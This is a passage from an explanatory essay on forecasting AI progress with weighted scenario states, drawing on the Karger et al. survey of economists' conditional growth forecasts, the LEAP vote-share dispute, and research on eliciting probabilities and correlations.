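A forecaster can combine states with a structural model by drawing the state first and using it to set the model's inputs. METR's simpler model would need only a separate compute path for each state. Its equations would then determine research output, which is proportional to compute raised to a power. That power is about 0.69 at the middle of METR's ranges, so a state with ten times as much compute would have about five times the research output, before any effects of automation. Compute and algorithms would then be correlated without the forecaster having to judge how fast algorithms improve in each state.

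Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the AI Futures Model, did something similar in the *Q2.5* update. The model doesn't include AI speeding up chip design and production, an effect that would make very slow takeoffs unlikely. Halstead therefore assigned each simulation to one of four equally likely states, each with a different maximum takeoff length: two years, five years, ten years or no limit. Because Halstead drew the limit independently of everything else, a short limit is as likely in a simulation where AI masters coding in 2028 as in one where it does so in 2040. A forecaster who expects robots and chip factories to be more advanced by 2040 could make the shorter limits more likely in the later simulations.

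Halstead also reweighted the simulations because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%. If only those two dates mattered, each simulation in which the coder arrives before January 2030 would count 0.86 times as much as before, and each one in which it arrives after January 2035 would count about twice as much. Within each period, the relationship between arrival date and takeoff speed is unchanged. Since later arrivals tend to have slower takeoffs in the model, the new weights also slow the overall takeoff forecast.

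States are most useful here for events that the equations leave out. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes a slowdown imposed by governments. A forecaster could add a slowdown state to get an unconditional forecast. Suppose this state has a weight of 30%, and the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 is 10% in it. Halstead's 60% would then fall to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. An investment boom is a riskier choice of state for a model like GATE, which already calculates how investment responds to progress. Raising the forecasts for compute and algorithms in the boom state would count that response twice.

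## Asking people for state probabilities and conditional forecasts

A forecaster who uses scenario states needs a probability for each state and a forecast of each quantity conditional on that state. A March 2026 survey collected both for AI. Its questions covered economic effects rather than the drivers of AI progress, but the answers show how consistent people's probabilities and conditional forecasts are with each other.

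### A survey with three AI scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours to complete. Of the 4,866 economists and AI experts the team contacted, 121 were in the final sample. The team reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for who had taken part.

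Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, writes publishable novels, and drives anywhere a person can.
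- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance programmer, compresses years of research into months or days, and writes prize-worthy novels. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home.

The descriptions concern what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

The scenarios as written leave gaps, since a world could match the rapid scenario in programming and the slow scenario in robotics. Karger and colleagues dealt with this by asking respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 picking the scenario that best matched the world. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Barring ties, exactly one scenario wins, so the three results are mutually exclusive and cover every case.

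Respondents then forecast several economic indicators, once overall and once for each scenario. The table shows median forecasts of average annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) from 2025 to 2030. The weights come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it.

| Group | Average weight on moderate or rapid | Growth if slow | Growth if moderate | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
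|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Public | 59% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

The economists' average weights were 38.6% for the slow scenario, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

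### Checking that the answers fit together

If the weights and conditional forecasts are consistent, their weighted average should equal the overall forecast. For the economists it nearly does:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%

The economists' overall forecast was 2.5%. The same check works for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Their medians for 2030 were 61.5%, 60.7% and 59.3% in the three scenarios. The weighted average is 60.8%, and their overall forecast was 61.0%.

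This is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. The figures are medians across people, and medians don't have to average out in this way. The growth forecasts are also so close together that almost any weights would give a similar average, and equal weights would give 2.63%.

Karger and colleagues also ran seven coherence checks on the answers and invited experts whose answers failed one to look at them again. Only one check led to exclusion. It required a person's overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest of their three scenario forecasts. This is a logical requirement for medians as well as averages. If someone's median growth is at least 2% in every scenario, the chance of growth below 2% is at most 50% in each scenario, and so is any weighted average of those chances.

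After revisions, 66 of the 69 economists gave an overall forecast for growth to 2030 that fell within the range of their own scenario forecasts. The team did not ask the public to revise their forecasts, and only 295 of 401 respondents passed the same check.

Another check compared the overall forecast directly with the weighted average, but its threshold was so loose that it would have caught little besides typing errors. As the paper defines it, the check flagged only differences greater than five times the overall forecast. Someone with an overall forecast of 2.5% could have had a weighted average as high as 15% without being flagged.

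Some of the checks tested more than logical consistency. One flagged people whose forecasts moved in the opposite direction to most other respondents' as AI progress sped up. The team told participants they could keep such answers, but inviting people to reconsider may still push them towards the majority. In a forecast with states, that push could change the sign of a correlation.

Ranges were harder to reconcile than medians. The survey asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. To fill the gap, Karger and colleagues merged slow and moderate into one state and worked out what its distribution had to be. With *p* for the weight of the rapid state, rearranging the law of total variance gives

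Variance in merged state = [overall variance − *p* × variance in rapid state − *p*(1 − *p*) × (gap between the two averages)²] ÷ (1 − *p*)

Sometimes the variance implied for the merged state is negative. Suppose someone gives the rapid state a weight of 30% and expects growth there to average 5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Overall, they expect 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The merged state must then average 1.43%, which is 3.57 points below the rapid state. That gap alone contributes 0.3 × 0.7 × 3.57² = 2.68 to the overall variance, but the person's forecast implies an overall variance of only 1, so no distribution for the merged state is consistent with their answers. They have given the rapid state too much weight, made its average too high, or made the overall range too narrow.

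Karger and colleagues report that 11% to 21% of the economists' fitted distributions were incoherent in this way, depending on the question. Their appendix gives lower figures for the economists, 6% to 16%, and 22% to 42% for the public. They dropped these cases from the analysis. Some of the incoherence may come from fitting a single bell curve to overall growth forecasts that should be mixtures of two. A forecaster can avoid the problem by asking for ranges within each state and calculating the overall range from them.

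### How much the scenarios explain

With slow and moderate merged, differences between the two states' averages account for 5.1% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 3.2% of the variance in their participation forecasts. By the upper bound derived earlier, these states can transmit a correlation between growth and participation of at most

√(0.051 × 0.032) = 0.04

With only two states, the averages always lie on a straight line, so the correlation the states produce is exactly as large as the limit allows. It is negative because growth is higher and participation lower in the rapid state. Keeping the slow and moderate states separate would help a little. If the median forecasts are used in place of averages, the between-state share for growth rises to about 8.5%, and the limit on the correlation rises to about 0.05.

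The between-state shares are small because average growth differs by only about 1 percentage point between the two states, while the standard deviation is 1.4 points in the merged state and 2.0 in the rapid one. A small share doesn't mean that the rapid state can be left out, though, because its wider spread makes it important for extreme outcomes. If growth is roughly normal in each state, the chance that it exceeds 5% a year is about 2.5% in the merged state and 19% in the rapid one. The rapid state then accounts for more than half of the total chance of such growth, even though its weight is only 14%.

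Growth and participation are also linked within the rapid scenario. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% had a median participation forecast of 56.6% for 2030, compared with 60.0% for the others. This 3.4-point gap is larger than the 2.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios for economists as a whole, but its size is uncertain because only about 15 economists were in the high-growth group. When the team pools everyone's forecasts, uncertainty about which economists are right moves growth and participation together, as the hidden factor does with company defaults.

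No one in the survey forecast compute, data or algorithms, so the results don't show how well states would work for these drivers. A scenario could explain far more of their variance than it does for growth and participation, because the drivers are much closer to AI progress. Growth and participation depend on recessions, ageing, trade and government policy, and many of the economists expected a long delay between new AI capabilities and their economic effects, citing electrification and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. But the scenarios describe capability, which is a result of the drivers, so they would have the same problems as other states defined by outcomes.

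Karger and colleagues used the same calculation to ask what economists disagree about. They split the variance of the growth forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' weights | 0.3% |

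They concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how fast AI will improve. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

The 0.3% would be tiny even if economists disagreed widely about AI progress. In the paper's formula, it equals the variance of the economists' weights for the rapid scenario multiplied by the squared gap between the states' average growth rates. That gap is so small that moving the weight from 6.7% to 20% changes expected growth by only about 0.13 percentage points. In an invented example in the paper's appendix, two forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% in the rapid scenario and about 2% otherwise, and differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance.

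Karger and colleagues note that their scenarios combine cognitive abilities with robotics, so two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may have different capabilities in mind. The calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. They think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That consistency supports their argument about disagreement, but it also suggests that cognitive abilities and robotics belong in separate states.

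The weights and the conditional forecasts may also refer to different events. Each weight is the probability that a scenario wins the panel's vote, while people answering the economic questions were asked to assume the scenario itself. A world slightly closer to "rapid" than to "moderate" would count as rapid in the vote but fall well short of the "rapid" description. Anyone who took that description literally would have forecast the effects of a more extreme world than the one they had given a probability to.

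### Vote shares and probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute had used the same three scenarios before, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month for three years. In the first report, published in November 2025, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

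Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that respondents had to choose among three ambitious scenarios. Bouchard thought even the slow one described something close to human-level general intelligence. None allowed for stagnation, and Bouchard worried that seeing such a list would lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

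Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in a personal capacity that the options covered every outcome because the question asked for the *best* match, and a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still match that scenario best. Murphy added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, that other LEAP questions allowed for very little progress, and that some people believed AI had already reached the slow scenario.

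Murphy is right that the options cover every case, but the slow state then includes both a complete standstill and steady improvement, which would have very different forecasts for compute and algorithms. The dispute over how demanding the slow scenario is also has no single answer, because the scenario bundles software with household robots and can be too slow for software and too fast for robots. In software, the measured task length was about 12 hours in February 2026, already longer than the scenario's eight-hour jobs. For household robots, Bouchard noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect machines comparable to the scenario's until mid-2032.

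Whether the list of options biased the answers is an empirical question. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had thought it required a lot of progress. Bouchard answered that the effect of a question's wording can't be seen in a single set of results, only by comparing two versions. Such comparisons have produced large differences. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. Murphy thought people could reasonably treat those as different questions, but agreed that wording matters and said that LEAP was testing its effect.

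Bouchard's other objection concerned what the percentages meant. LEAP had asked what share of its panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, and the report presented the answers as probabilities. The expected share of votes for the rapid scenario is

Expected share = Σ P(world) × share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in that world

Suppose one forecaster is certain that the panel will split 30% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid. Another thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone votes "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both should answer 20% for "rapid". That is the second forecaster's probability of the rapid scenario, but the first forecaster thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean a 55% chance of winning.

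The first forecaster is sure that the moderate scenario will win, but using the vote shares as state weights would put half of the weight on the other two scenarios.

Murphy defended the question because it can be settled. Nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly, but the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate forecasts. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (titotal, 2025) took up Bouchard's objection, and a reader of that post added that researchers often ask about other people's opinions to get more honest answers. Both are good reasons to ask about votes, but a vote share is still not a probability. After titotal pressed the point, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the panel's forecasters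 admitted misreading the question.

Karger and colleagues' version avoids the error because it asks for the probability that a scenario will be the most common choice. However, respondents saw LEAP's preliminary vote shares (29.8% slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid) next to the question. Vote shares are a different quantity from the probabilities respondents had to estimate, and seeing them may have influenced the answers. The economists' average for the moderate scenario, 47.4%, is almost the same as LEAP's, though their average for the rapid scenario is much lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the 14% as the chance of the rapid scenario "materializing", which omits that the scenario only has to be the closest of three.

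In February 2026, LEAP ran a shorter version of the economic survey. Its economists gave the rapid scenario a median weight of 20%, compared with 10% in Karger and colleagues' sample, but their median growth forecast for that scenario was similar (3.0%, compared with 3.3%). The panels had different members, so the difference in weights may not mean that economists changed their minds. If they did, they updated the weights and kept the conditional forecasts roughly the same, which is how forecasters using states should respond to news about AI progress.

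However, the LEAP economists' overall growth forecast stayed at 2.5%. Weighting their scenario forecasts of 2.3%, 2.8% and 3.0% by their median probabilities, rescaled to sum to 100%, gives about 2.7%. The gap is small, and combining medians is only approximate. But Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the historical growth rates shown on the screen, and overall forecasts would be especially prone to this.

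### Why detailed scenarios seem likely

Vivid descriptions of states can distort the weights people give them. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together.

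The invasion and the suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of ranking the pair higher the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives a reason for the suspension, so adding it makes the story more convincing even though it lowers the probability.

People can make the same mistake with AI scenarios. Karger and colleagues' descriptions cover five areas: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Suppose each area has a 60% chance of reaching some level by 2030. The chance that all five reach it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, if the areas are independent, and 60% if they always advance together. A reader who finds the full scenario convincing may give it about 60% without considering how closely the areas are linked.

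Asking which scenario best matches the outcome reduces the problem, since a scenario can be voted the best match without every detail coming true. A forecaster can reduce it further by defining each state with a single threshold, such as a level of average investment over the period, and leaving the illustrative details out of the definition. Asking about frequencies may also help. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of students committed the conjunction fallacy when they estimated percentages of men in a health survey, but only 25% did when they estimated how many out of 100 men. The equivalent question for states would be how many of 100 possible futures contain an investment boom.

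### Judging the correlation directly

People may be better at judging correlations than the scenario-state method assumes. The method uses states to spare people that task. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing Dependence*, compared six ways of asking about the relationship between two quantities. One method asked participants to state a correlation, and another asked them to rate the strength of the relationship on a scale. The other four asked, respectively, for a forecast of one quantity given the other, a conditional probability, the probability of a joint outcome, and the probability that two cases would rank in the same order on both quantities.

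Stating the correlation directly was the most accurate method in two experiments. Participants also found it easier than the alternatives, and their answers varied less. Unlike some of the other methods, it did not lead to mathematically inconsistent answers. Training and familiarity with the quantities improved performance somewhat.

Part of the reason may be that small errors in a probability become large errors in a correlation. If two drivers follow a joint normal distribution and *q* is the chance that one is above its average given that the other is, then

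Correlation = sin(π × (*q* − ½))

A conditional probability of 67% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, while 60% corresponds to 0.31 and 75% to 0.71. Few people could say with confidence which of these three probabilities is right for compute and algorithms.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that conditional judgements are always easier, but they did not test scenario states. Participants related two quantities to each other, whereas an expert forecasting by state relates one driver to an outside event such as an investment boom. The researchers also needed quantities with known correlations to score the answers, and the correlations between the drivers of AI progress are not known.

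Clemen, Fischer and Winkler also found that averaging the answers from several methods could improve accuracy. A forecaster using states can apply this by also asking experts for the correlation directly. In the five-year example, the states imply a correlation of 0.5 between compute and algorithms. If the experts say 0.3, the forecaster could use the average, 0.4, and move the outer states' averages from 1 to 0.89 standard deviations from the trend, widening the ranges within the states to compensate. A large difference between the two answers would also be a reason to check for a link that the states leave out.

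### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The British government and the OECD left probabilities out of their AI scenarios, and some researchers agree with this approach. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to stop debating precise probabilities and concentrate on plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and be difficult to handle, especially where little preparation exists. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

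Sarma and colleagues base their case partly on the poor quality of the available probabilities. Forecasts of general AI have almost no track record, and they depend heavily on definitions and wording. Sarma and colleagues also argue that a probability alone is of little use to a decision-maker. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

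Climate scientists had a similar argument in 2001, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities. Stephen Schneider wrote in *Nature* that policymakers would have to guess the probabilities, despite knowing less than the scientists. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on future human choices, and that assigning probabilities to those choices would give a false impression of knowledge.

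Schneider's worry applies to AI. A reader who sees three scenarios without weights may treat them as equally likely, which would give the rapid scenario a 33% probability, more than twice the economists' average. Planners who consider only plausible scenarios are still assigning weights, because ruling out a scenario as implausible amounts to giving it a weight close to zero.

How precise the weights need to be depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if AI progress is rapid, but is otherwise useless. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the rapid state has a weight above 10%. The middle half of Karger and colleagues' economists gave weights from 6.7% to 20%, so they would disagree about whether to buy it. If the precaution would prevent $1 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 1%, and nearly all the economists would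 agree to buy it. RAND's advice suits decisions like the second, where the stakes are high enough that the exact weight hardly matters.

A forecast of the drivers' combined growth requires a weight for each state. A forecaster who distrusts any single set of weights can publish the forecasts for each state and show how the overall forecast changes over a range of weights.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different levels of investment. Forecasts by state partly answer these questions, but they can mislead readers who treat them as estimates of a policy's effects. Investment can improve algorithms, but better algorithms also attract investment, so a government that subsidised chips might get less algorithmic progress than the forecast for an investment boom suggests. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning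 about the gap between their slow and rapid scenarios, because worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from the others in ways besides AI.

RAND's review recommends agreeing in advance on events that would make planners reassess their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. With weighted states, forecasters can also say in advance how much such an event should change the weights. Suppose the event has an 80% chance of happening by a given date if progress is on course to be rapid, and a 20% chance otherwise. If it happens, the economists' weight for the rapid state should rise from 14% to 39% under Bayes' theorem.
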